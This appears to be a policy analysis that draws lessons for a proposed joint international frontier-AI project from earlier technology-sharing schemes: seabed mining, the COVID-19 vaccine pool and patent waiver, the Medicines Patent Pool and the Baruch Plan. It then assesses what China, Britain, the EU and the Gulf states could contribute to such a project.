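The Allied shipping pool, the oil-sharing agreement and Intelsat all left private operators in charge, and Euratom took ownership of nuclear material when there was little industry to object. Two later schemes called for companies to share their technology. Under the United Nations Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, mining companies would have had to sell their equipment designs and know-how to an international competitor, but this requirement never took effect. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked drug companies to share what they knew about making COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments, but the leading vaccine makers ignored the request. Governments helped the companies in both cases.

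### The seabed miners

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in potato-sized lumps, called nodules, that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind." Developing countries wanted to mine it themselves as well as collect royalties, but Western companies were developing the equipment. In 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise called the parallel system, in which private companies and an international mining company, the Enterprise, would both mine the seabed. *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* (1982), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the draft rules. A company would apply for an area big enough for two mines, and the international authority would reserve one. The company would also pay fees and a share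 of its profits, which would help finance the Enterprise.

Kissinger's package included the duty to transfer technology, so the US government had proposed the rule it later rejected. The duty was narrower than its critics implied. A company would have to sell its mining technology, including designs, operating instructions and training, to the Enterprise or a developing country only if the buyer couldn't get suitable technology on the open market. The sale would be on "fair and reasonable commercial terms," and arbitrators would settle disputes over price. The duty didn't cover technology for processing the metals, and it would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

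The mining companies, which had formed international consortia to share the costs, objected that they would lose trade secrets and that a forced sale would never repay their investment. They also warned that some equipment, such as systems for holding a ship in position, had military uses. GAO thought these fears were exaggerated. A study for the US Bureau of Mines had listed 34 companies that could design a mining system, and the treaty let states withhold information essential to their security.

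The consortia had better grounds for some of their other complaints. The treaty tied a limit on production to growth in demand for nickel, which would have left room for at most 15 mines in the first 20 years. Fifteen years after mining began, a conference could start rewriting the rules for future contracts. The treaty also guaranteed socialist Eastern Europe three seats on the authority's 36-member council, but guaranteed the United States none. By early 1982 the consortia had cut their spending by about 75%, and banks said they would not lend unless the treaty changed.

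President Reagan paused negotiations on the UN Law of the Sea treaty in 1981 to review it. In January 1982 he listed his conditions for accepting it, including no compulsory transfer of private technology. The conference adopted the treaty on April 30 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. In July Reagan announced that he would not sign. When the treaty opened for signature that December, 22 other countries rejected it, according to a later GAO report.

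Company pressure explains part of this decision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1981) attributes Reagan's review partly to criticism from the public and private sectors. The lawyer Northcutt Ely, a prominent critic, criticized the treaty in *One OPEC Is Enough*. His clients included the consortium Ocean Mining Associates, whose president praised the American vote.

But the industry was divided. According to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982), an official at another major consortium thought the United States should sign. The conference had just guaranteed six consortia the right to mine the sites they were exploring, and the official doubted that any board would finance a mine without secure title. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the conference, thought ideological conservatives in the administration had defeated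 pragmatic ones. A letter by Bandow (1982), a former US deputy representative at the talks, supports Koh's view. Bandow objects to redistributing income "under the control of the third world" as well as to transferring American technology. The companies supplied many of the arguments, but if the administration had cared only about their profits, it would have had good reason to keep negotiating.

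The industry also had less reason to care about the rules. Marine policy researchers Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the economic prospects for seabed mining were crumbling while governments argued. Governments then rewrote the rules. Under the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994), the article on compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply," and the Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or form joint ventures. The agreement also removed the production ceiling and effectively assured the United States of a council seat.

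The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified the convention. In 2012 Lockheed Martin, a member of one of the original consortia, joined oil and telecommunications companies in urging the Senate to approve it. Thirty-four Republican senators, enough to block a treaty, declared their opposition, and this time the companies lost. The 1994 agreement had already removed the technology duty. Nobody learned whether mining companies would have obeyed that duty, because no commercial mining had begun in the international seabed area by 2024.

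### The COVID-19 pool

WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool on May 29, 2020. It invited owners to voluntarily license their patents, data, know-how and materials such as cell lines, preferably to any qualified manufacturer in the world.

The industry had rejected the idea the day before. The drug makers' international federation, IFPMA (2020), criticized worldwide licenses as one-size-fits-all and said companies should tailor terms to each product and country. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the pool "nonsense," according to FDAnews' *Pharma CEOs Slam WHO's Patent Sharing Pool for COVID-19 Products*. He also said it was "dangerous" to take intellectual property from companies investing billions of dollars. Thomas Cueni, the federation's head, argued that know-how mattered more than patents. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International replied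 in *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19 Pool* (2020) that the pool covered know-how too.

For over three years, only public bodies contributed.

| Date | Contributor | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Spanish National Research Council | Public | Antibody test |
| May 2022 | US National Institutes of Health | Public | 11 technologies, including three vaccine candidates |
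| August 2023 | Medigen, a Taiwanese company | Private | Vaccine |
| August 2023 | Spanish National Research Council; University of Chile | Public | Vaccine candidate; antibody-testing method |
| January 2024 | SD Biosensor, a South Korean company | Private | Rapid tests |

Both private companies joined after WHO declared in May 2023 that the emergency was over. SD Biosensor did agree to share know-how and materials as well as legal rights, according to Medicines Patent Pool's *Rapid diagnostic testing (RDT) technology*.

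The pool had other problems besides the companies' refusal. Wemos, a Dutch health organization, found in *Make pooling work to end pandemics* (2022) that the pool had few staff, little money and no strategy for approaching owners. Only 43 of WHO's 194 member states endorsed it, six of them European. The pool hesitated to accept products that regulators had not yet approved, and two developers lost interest after approval brought them other partners.

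Governments also missed their best chance to insist on sharing. In 2020 they were paying companies to develop vaccines and ordering doses in advance. AstraZeneca, for example, had reportedly received $1.2 billion from a US agency. Wemos notes that rich countries could have made joining the pool a condition of these contracts. Once the companies had working vaccines and far more orders than they could fill, governments had much less to bargain with.

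### Making a vaccine without the leading companies

In June 2021 WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as the center of a program to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna sold. Herder and Benavides (2024), in *Our project, your problem?*, interviewed 35 people involved in or close to the program. The original budget was based on the assumption that an experienced company would teach Afrigen the process. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac all declined, and Afrigen's chief executive recalled that they "didn't even want to talk."

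Afrigen went ahead anyway and had a candidate vaccine within six months. A Johannesburg laboratory used published information to design the vaccine's DNA template, and Afrigen bought a machine from a Canadian firm to enclose the mRNA in fat particles. The US National Institutes of Health later trained some of Afrigen's scientists.

When Herder and Benavides finished their interviews in January 2024, the program's candidate vaccine was still far from ready for people to use. A French laboratory was testing it on hamsters, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines had shrunk. Donors had committed $117 million by then. The program now works with 15 manufacturers on products for other diseases, such as dengue and influenza, according to WHO. It gave those manufacturers skills that the leading companies had refused to teach, but too late to help much in the pandemic.

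Those companies did share know-how when they could choose the partner and the terms. AstraZeneca transferred its vaccine technology to Bio-Manguinhos, a Brazilian state manufacturer, under an exclusive contract. Pfizer offered to let Bio-Manguinhos do only the last step, putting finished vaccine into vials, and Bio-Manguinhos refused.

### The patent waiver

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend intellectual property rules, including those on patents and trade secrets, for COVID-19 products such as vaccines, tests and treatments. On May 5, 2021, the Biden administration supported a waiver for vaccines. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, told the news agency AFP that he was "not at all" in favor and wanted existing factories to produce more instead (Manila Bulletin, *Pfizer CEO 'not at all' in favor of US patent waiver*, 2021).

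Drug companies lobbied hard against the waiver. PhRMA, the American industry's main trade group, reported spending about $30 million on federal lobbying in 2021, though that total also covered drug prices and other issues. The campaign failed to prevent Biden's announcement. But the WTO works by consensus, and the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, all with large drug industries, continued to resist. Germany, the home of BioNTech, was particularly opposed.

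The WTO's compromise of June 17, 2022, applied only to vaccines. For five years, developing countries could let a manufacturer use a vaccine patent without the owner's consent and export most of what it made. WTO rules already allowed such compulsory licenses, so the main change was the freedom to export. The compromise did not require companies to disclose their trade secrets. Members failed to agree on extending it to tests and treatments, and by early 2024 no country had notified the WTO that it was using the compromise.

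It is hard to say how much a broad waiver would have achieved. Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents in some poorer countries during the pandemic, but *The Future of Epidemic and Pandemic Vaccines* points out that manufacturers would take a risk if they relied on such a promise to build factories, because it might not be enforceable. Even with a permanent right to copy the vaccine, they would have had to work out the manufacturing process themselves, as Afrigen did. Cueni's argument about know-how was therefore partly right, although his own member companies were withholding that know-how.

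### Why companies license medicines

The same companies have been much more willing to work with the Medicines Patent Pool, a Geneva organization founded in 2010. It asks a patent owner for a license covering poorer countries, then lets generic manufacturers make the drug there. IFPMA praised it in 2020 as a better model than WHO's pool, citing its licenses for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C drugs. In November 2021 Pfizer used it to license Paxlovid, its COVID-19 pill, for 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population.

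The arrangement still attracts large companies. In May 2026 the Swiss company Roche licensed its flu drug baloxavir for 129 countries (Santos, 2026, *MPP Signs Multiple Regional Agreements To Expand Access To Flu Antiviral Medicine*). By late September the Medicines Patent Pool had signed up 11 manufacturers in nine countries, including India, China, Uganda and Ukraine.

Territorial limits explain much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug earns its owner $10 billion a year, of which $9.7 billion comes from rich countries. A license for poor countries alone puts $300 million at risk. If generic makers sell $200 million of the drug there and pay a 5% royalty, the owner gets back $10 million, so it loses at most $290 million, or 2.9% of its income. A worldwide license would put the whole $10 billion at risk.

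The owner may accept 2.9% to avoid a worse outcome. In 1998, 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a law that would have made cheaper medicines available during its AIDS epidemic. They dropped the case in 2001 after an international outcry. Thailand and Brazil later issued compulsory licenses for HIV drugs. A voluntary license improves a company's reputation and lets it set the terms before a government does.

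Pills are also much easier to copy than vaccines. A patent must describe the drug, and a competent chemist can usually work out how to make it. Regulators will approve the copy if it puts the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same rate. The original company has little to teach, so licensing doesn't take its scientists away from other work.

The drawback of this approach is that the owner decides what to share. A lawyer for the Medicines Patent Pool told Herder and Benavides that the organization could only ask companies for a license, and had to accept a refusal. Herder and Benavides note that such licenses often exclude countries that could manufacture at scale, such as Brazil. More demanding agreements are possible with willing partners. On October 30, 2026, the Belgian biotechnology firm SwiftPharma signed a binding contract to transfer a plant-based manufacturing method to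 South Africa, according to Medicines Patent Pool's *MPP, SwiftPharma and CSIR sign technology transfer agreement* (2026). Sharing its method may bring a young company a partner and a market, which Pfizer already had.

### When the government owned the technology

In 1946 the United States proposed to share control of nuclear technology that its government already owned, including the atomic bombs, the plants that made their fuel and the patents. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the UN on June 14.

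Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

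The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent to work and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Private interests had a small influence on the Baruch Plan. Baruch's advisers included a mining executive, and his version softened the committee's call for international ownership of uranium mines. But the Soviet Union mainly objected to the veto rule, foreign inspectors and an American monopoly that would last until Washington was satisfied. A government that owned every frontier model could face the same objections.

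| Case | Who owned the asset | Was unwritten know-how needed? | What the owners were offered | What governments threatened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining, 1976–1994 | Private consortia | Some, though suppliers sold much of it | A commercial price and access to mine sites | To refuse mining contracts to companies that would not sell | Governments dropped the duty before mining began |
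| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2022 | Private companies, many with public funding | Yes | Negotiable royalties and a better reputation | To suspend patent rights | Leading makers stayed out; the waiver was narrow |
| Medicines Patent Pool, since 2010 | Mostly private companies | Little, for most pills | Royalties in some countries, protected rich markets and a better reputation | Compulsory licenses in some countries | Many companies licensed treatments |
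| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US government | Yes | Protection from other countries' bombs | To punish violators without a veto | The Soviet Union did not accept it |

### What carries over to AI

Four cases are too few to show how often private owners block sharing, and governments attempted each scheme for different reasons. The cases are more useful for judging which terms a joint AI project could copy.

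Territorial limits like the Medicines Patent Pool's would work better for access to a hosted AI model than for access to its weights. Roche can license baloxavir for 129 countries because regulators and patent law keep the cheap copies out of its main markets. If Anthropic served Claude from its own data centers, it could similarly restrict a cheap license to public hospitals in the partner states. That restriction would be harder to enforce once a partner held the weights. A company willing to license the service might therefore refuse to license the weights.

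The vaccine contracts suggest that governments should ask for know-how before they pay. Ellen 't Hoen, a medicines law expert quoted by Wemos, wants every government that funds pandemic products to set sharing requirements in advance. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, so governments would have this leverage mainly over training runs that a joint project paid for. Even then, the contract should specify teaching sessions and staff time, because a license to use a method doesn't require the company to explain it.

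A joint project could also try to rebuild what the companies wouldn't share, as Afrigen did. But Afrigen was copying a fixed product, and university scientists understood much of the underlying biology. Frontier AI companies keep many of their best methods secret and replace their models within months, so a team that needed a year to reproduce a model would finish with an outdated system. Rebuilding makes more sense for a project that wants a capable model than for one that needs the best one available.

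Companies had no vote in the seabed or WTO negotiations, so they needed governments to act on their objections. At the WTO, drug companies could fail to persuade the US government and still benefit from opposition in Europe. The seabed treaty went ahead without the United States, but a joint AI project could hardly do so because most of the assets are American. AI companies that opposed the project would need to persuade only one government. If that government was already hostile to international bodies, as Reagan's was to the seabed authority, the companies might not need to lobby.

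Even if companies such as Anthropic agreed to take part, the states would still have to settle whether sharing or inspection comes first, the problem that stopped the Baruch Plan. Japan might want a copy of the model before it let inspectors into its data centers, while Washington might want the inspections first. The partners could divide the exchange into small steps, with each side opening some sites or sharing an older model before the next step.

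## Is the obstacle smaller in China, Europe or the Gulf states?

An American president needs a willing company, or a law that survives in court, before handing a frontier model to another state. Many people in Washington assume that Xi Jinping needs neither. If they are right, private ownership is mainly an American problem. European governments own large computers but have almost no frontier companies to commit to a shared project. The Gulf monarchies own AI developers and are building huge data centers, but they depend on American chips.

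### Who owns China's AI companies

Private investors own most of China's leading AI developers, and some founders have as firm a grip as their American counterparts.

| Company | Models | Who runs or controls it | State's known stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Small holdings through a national AI fund and state telecom companies |
| Alibaba | Qwen | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | About 1% of a subsidiary |
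| ByteDance | Doubao | Its founders; global investors own more than half | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Its founder, Yang Zhilin; Alibaba is a large investor | No known controlling stake |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Its founders and early backers; listed in Hong Kong | Minority stakes held by city government funds |

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan of his own. Many people had instead expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026) puts the national AI fund's direct stake at about 0.28%.

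The state's presence grew in October, when DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors. A start-up with a less wealthy founder would find it harder to avoid state money. State-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026), though that figure is old and covers every industry.

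### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

Chinese officials can usually influence a company without owning shares in it. State funds do sometimes buy about 1% of a subsidiary with special rights attached, much like a golden share. The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, bought in 2021, came with one of three board seats. Party rules call for a Communist Party branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. A branch can pass on instructions and report on managers, but it lacks the expertise to train a model. Developers must also register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, so officials can keep a model off the Chinese market.

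Beijing controls people more tightly than Washington could. Some leading researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad since early 2026. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials have extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. The rule can keep an engineer in China, but she can still leave DeepSeek for Tencent, start her own company or do mediocre work. She would also have to meet foreign colleagues in a joint project, so Beijing would have to relax the rule for the people it most wants to keep.

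The Chinese state has overridden private owners most clearly when they tried to sell their companies. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had Chinese founders but had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

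Beijing has also used a private company's technology in a bargain with Washington. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. This gave Beijing a veto over the sale. In January 2026, after negotiations between the two governments, a new American-led venture took over the business with a licensed copy of the algorithm. The precedent is encouraging for a joint project, although the deal took more than five years and covered software that already existed.

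Officials have had less success telling companies how to build new models. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, they reportedly encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Regulators may also know less about the companies than outsiders assume. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). If they had, two of China's best-known AI companies had been relying on an American competitor without the regulator's knowledge.

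The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers its AI companies because seizing them could destroy their performance. The companies need elite engineers, commercial customers, contact with foreign researchers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized company that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Beijing can instead surround the companies with resources it controls. State-owned enterprises are expanding their data centers, and the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services.

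China has not seized a leading AI company, so the argument rests on incentives and official documents. Beijing might risk seizing one during a war over Taiwan, or if American companies crossed a dangerous capability threshold while Chinese companies ignored the government's guidance. Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access to come before expropriation. Those measures might be enough to obtain DeepSeek's current model for a joint project, but they would do much less to make Liang's team build a better one for foreigners.

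### What this means for a US-Chinese bargain

The two governments have only begun to cooperate on advanced AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A month later, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. Foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet, but a company would normally need a license to install one on servers abroad.

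Parts of the draft would suit a joint project. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that joint research using foreign resources would qualify for automatic licenses. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, would get further help with technology sharing. But Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defense. Chinese models would therefore be harder to share if they were closely tied to the state.

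The US and Chinese governments also tend to see each other's companies as arms of the state. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026 (CISTEC, *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止*, 2026), and Alibaba sued. Chinese analysts point to Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and to reports that the company's engineers work inside the National Security Agency. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved with China's military.

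These beliefs could turn an honest failure into a diplomatic crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington promises Beijing an American model, and Beijing thinks the promise is equally likely to be sincere or a bluff. A bluffing government would deliver 10% of the time. If Beijing assumes that a sincere president can order the delivery, it might expect a sincere promise to be kept 95% of the time. If the model then failed to arrive, Beijing's estimate that Washington was sincere would fall from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If Beijing instead understood that a sincere president might succeed only 45% of the time, the same failure would lower its estimate to 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.90), or about 38%. Washington could make the same mistake if DeepSeek's researchers quietly stopped contributing. Each side would benefit from explaining its own legal and practical limits before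 it signed.

Much of what China could contribute is already public. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A joint project could use those weights without a treaty, but it could never withdraw them from everyone else. The draft rules would therefore exempt technology that companies have already released, and would give new open releases automatic licenses.

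China's more valuable promise would therefore concern models its companies have not yet released. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They also raised the possibility of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offenses. Such a law would help China keep a promise to stop open releases, but it could also deter Chinese researchers from explaining training methods to American colleagues unless the treaty clearly protected them.

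### Britain and Google DeepMind

One of the world's leading AI teams is based in Britain but belongs to Google, which bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Britain screens foreign takeovers on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act covers only deals completed since November 2020, so ministers can't use it to reopen the purchase, but they could use it to examine a future sale of the London business.

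Parliament could go further. In April 2025 it passed a law in a single Saturday sitting that let ministers direct the Scunthorpe steelworks, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces. Ministers took control of the works without buying them. A similar law for DeepMind could give them control of its London offices and any computers there, but not of the copies of Gemini, Google's main model family, on servers in the United States. Google could also close the London team's accounts within minutes, and the researchers could move to California.

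British law might even make it harder to hire those researchers. DeepMind has reportedly used agreements that stop some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. British courts, unlike California's, uphold such agreements if they are reasonable. If a joint project recruited a DeepMind scientist in London, it might have to wait up to a year for her to start, unless Google waived the agreement or Parliament made an exception.

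Britain has had more success with agreements. In December 2025 the government announced a partnership with DeepMind that gives British scientists priority access to some of the company's scientific tools. The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models that companies choose to share, and its evaluators would be useful to any joint project. Britain's public computers would add little. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful of them when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Britain would need Google's consent to contribute Gemini, and Google would have to obey American export law even if the British half of the team wrote much of the code.

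### Could Europe build without the companies?

The European Union cannot nationalize a company, because its treaties leave the rules on property ownership to the member states. It can regulate American companies that sell in Europe, and under its AI Act the European Commission can request information about their general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their sale. These powers would not let the EU give an American model such as Claude to a joint project, so Europe has more reason than most to try building one as a public project.

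European states already share supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools EU and national money. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is roughly €7 billion, or about €1 billion a year. Anthropic has promised to pay Google and Amazon more than twenty times as much each year. EuroHPC's fastest machine, JUPITER in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By then EuroHPC had also chosen 13 "AI factories," which give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help, and it added six more that October.

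The shared research projects are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, in which some 20 organizations are building open language models for European languages, began in February 2025 with €37.4 million for three years. That would barely cover two of the $20 million salaries that might be needed to keep key researchers at a nationalized Anthropic. In November 2025, the European Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a "CERN for AI." RAISE is meant to pool data, computing and talent for scientists who use AI, so it could succeed without producing a frontier model.

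Public teams have nevertheless produced competent models. The best example comes from Switzerland, outside the EU, where two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

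6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Apertus, released two and a half years later, used about a third as many. Forethought's draft treaty would restrict private training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 160 times what Apertus used.

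JUPITER could not close that gap by itself. If each of its chips performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, the machine would take about three years and four months to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to support them. If the newer chips averaged 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, one gigafactory could finish the same run in under four months.

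The gigafactories show that public money could buy enough compute for a serious attempt, though private consortia would provide much of the investment and American firms would supply most of the chips. Learning what to run on that compute is harder. A public team could save much of the early work by starting from a Chinese open-weight model, but it would still have to discover recent training methods for itself while American companies moved ahead. Europe could build a good public model this way, and perhaps a safer one, but it would need to hire many people from frontier companies to build the best.

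Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the most likely private partner. It publishes the weights of many of its models and works with the French armed forces. In September 2025 investors valued it at €11.7 billion, less than 1% of what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. A few European governments could afford to buy it outright, so price is a much smaller obstacle than in the United States. But its models are behind the frontier, and its founders, who came from DeepMind and Meta, could probably find work elsewhere easily.

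After that round, ASML was Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. The Dutch government does not control ASML, but it licenses exports of the company's advanced machines. Under American pressure, it has never allowed the most advanced kind to go to China. The Dutch government could threaten to stop deliveries and repairs to chipmakers that supplied a joint project's competitors. The American government also has leverage over ASML, because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for those machines.

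In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks. It was able to restrain a company on its own soil, but it also needed the company's factories in China.

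### The Gulf states

The rulers of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can commit money and companies to a shared project faster than the leaders of any other government considered here. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both MGX, an investment fund with stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and G42, the country's main AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and models, and the crown prince chairs it. No parliament or independent shareholder is likely to stop either country from joining.

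Gulf rulers' power to commit companies by decree also makes their promises less secure, because they can withdraw a company such as G42 the same way. A foreign partner would struggle to enforce the agreement in a local court. Partners could ask for money in advance, or for data centers in several countries, so that the project could continue if Abu Dhabi withdrew.

The Gulf developers also depend on foreign technology. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory, trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips that it rented through Amazon. In 2025 researchers at an Abu Dhabi university built the first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model, on top of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The state could not have had either model built without American chips or Chinese weights. Most of the researchers are also foreigners, and the state can't compel them to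 stay.

The US government decides how much compute the Gulf states can offer. In November 2025 it authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At the rate assumed for a gigafactory, 35,000 chips would take about 11 months to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Abu Dhabi is building a much larger campus, but OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate its first big cluster. To commit that cluster to a joint project, Abu Dhabi would need the cooperation of OpenAI as well as the US government.

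Under American pressure, the Gulf company G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Belfield proposes using similar leverage more generally, by allowing only states with internationally certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. This would give the Gulf states a strong reason to accept a joint project's rules. China would have less reason to accept them because it is developing its own chips.

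### What each government could deliver in a year

The table is a judgment based on governments' present powers and assets. It assumes that they sign a treaty and then have 12 months to contribute something useful.

| Government | Restraint on private training | Compute | An existing model | A team for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible if Congress acts quickly | Large, by contract | The best available, if a company agrees | The strongest, if the staff agree |
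| China | Likely, by administrative order | Substantial, but short of advanced chips | Likely, though many are already public | Staff who can't easily leave the country but may hold back |
| Britain | Possible by act of Parliament, for work in Britain | Small | Gemini only with Google's consent | Evaluators, and DeepMind staff who choose to join |
| EU and its members | Limits on sales soon; a training ban would take longer | Public supercomputers | Public models, and Mistral's by contract | Academic teams, and Mistral by contract |
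| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Likely, by decree | Potentially large, with US permission | Falcon and other models behind the frontier | Mostly foreign staff, who could leave |

The Netherlands would have a different role, since it could threaten to withhold ASML's machines but could not offer a model or large computer. The threat would work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had.

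China has an advantage in the first year if the project mainly needs companies to stop something, such as training a model. Its officials can deny a license or a registration without waiting for a legislature or a court, though other countries would want inspectors to confirm that the training had stopped. If the project needs to build the most capable model, China's power over its companies helps much less. Beijing would need Liang's researchers to want the project to succeed, just as Washington would need Anthropic's.
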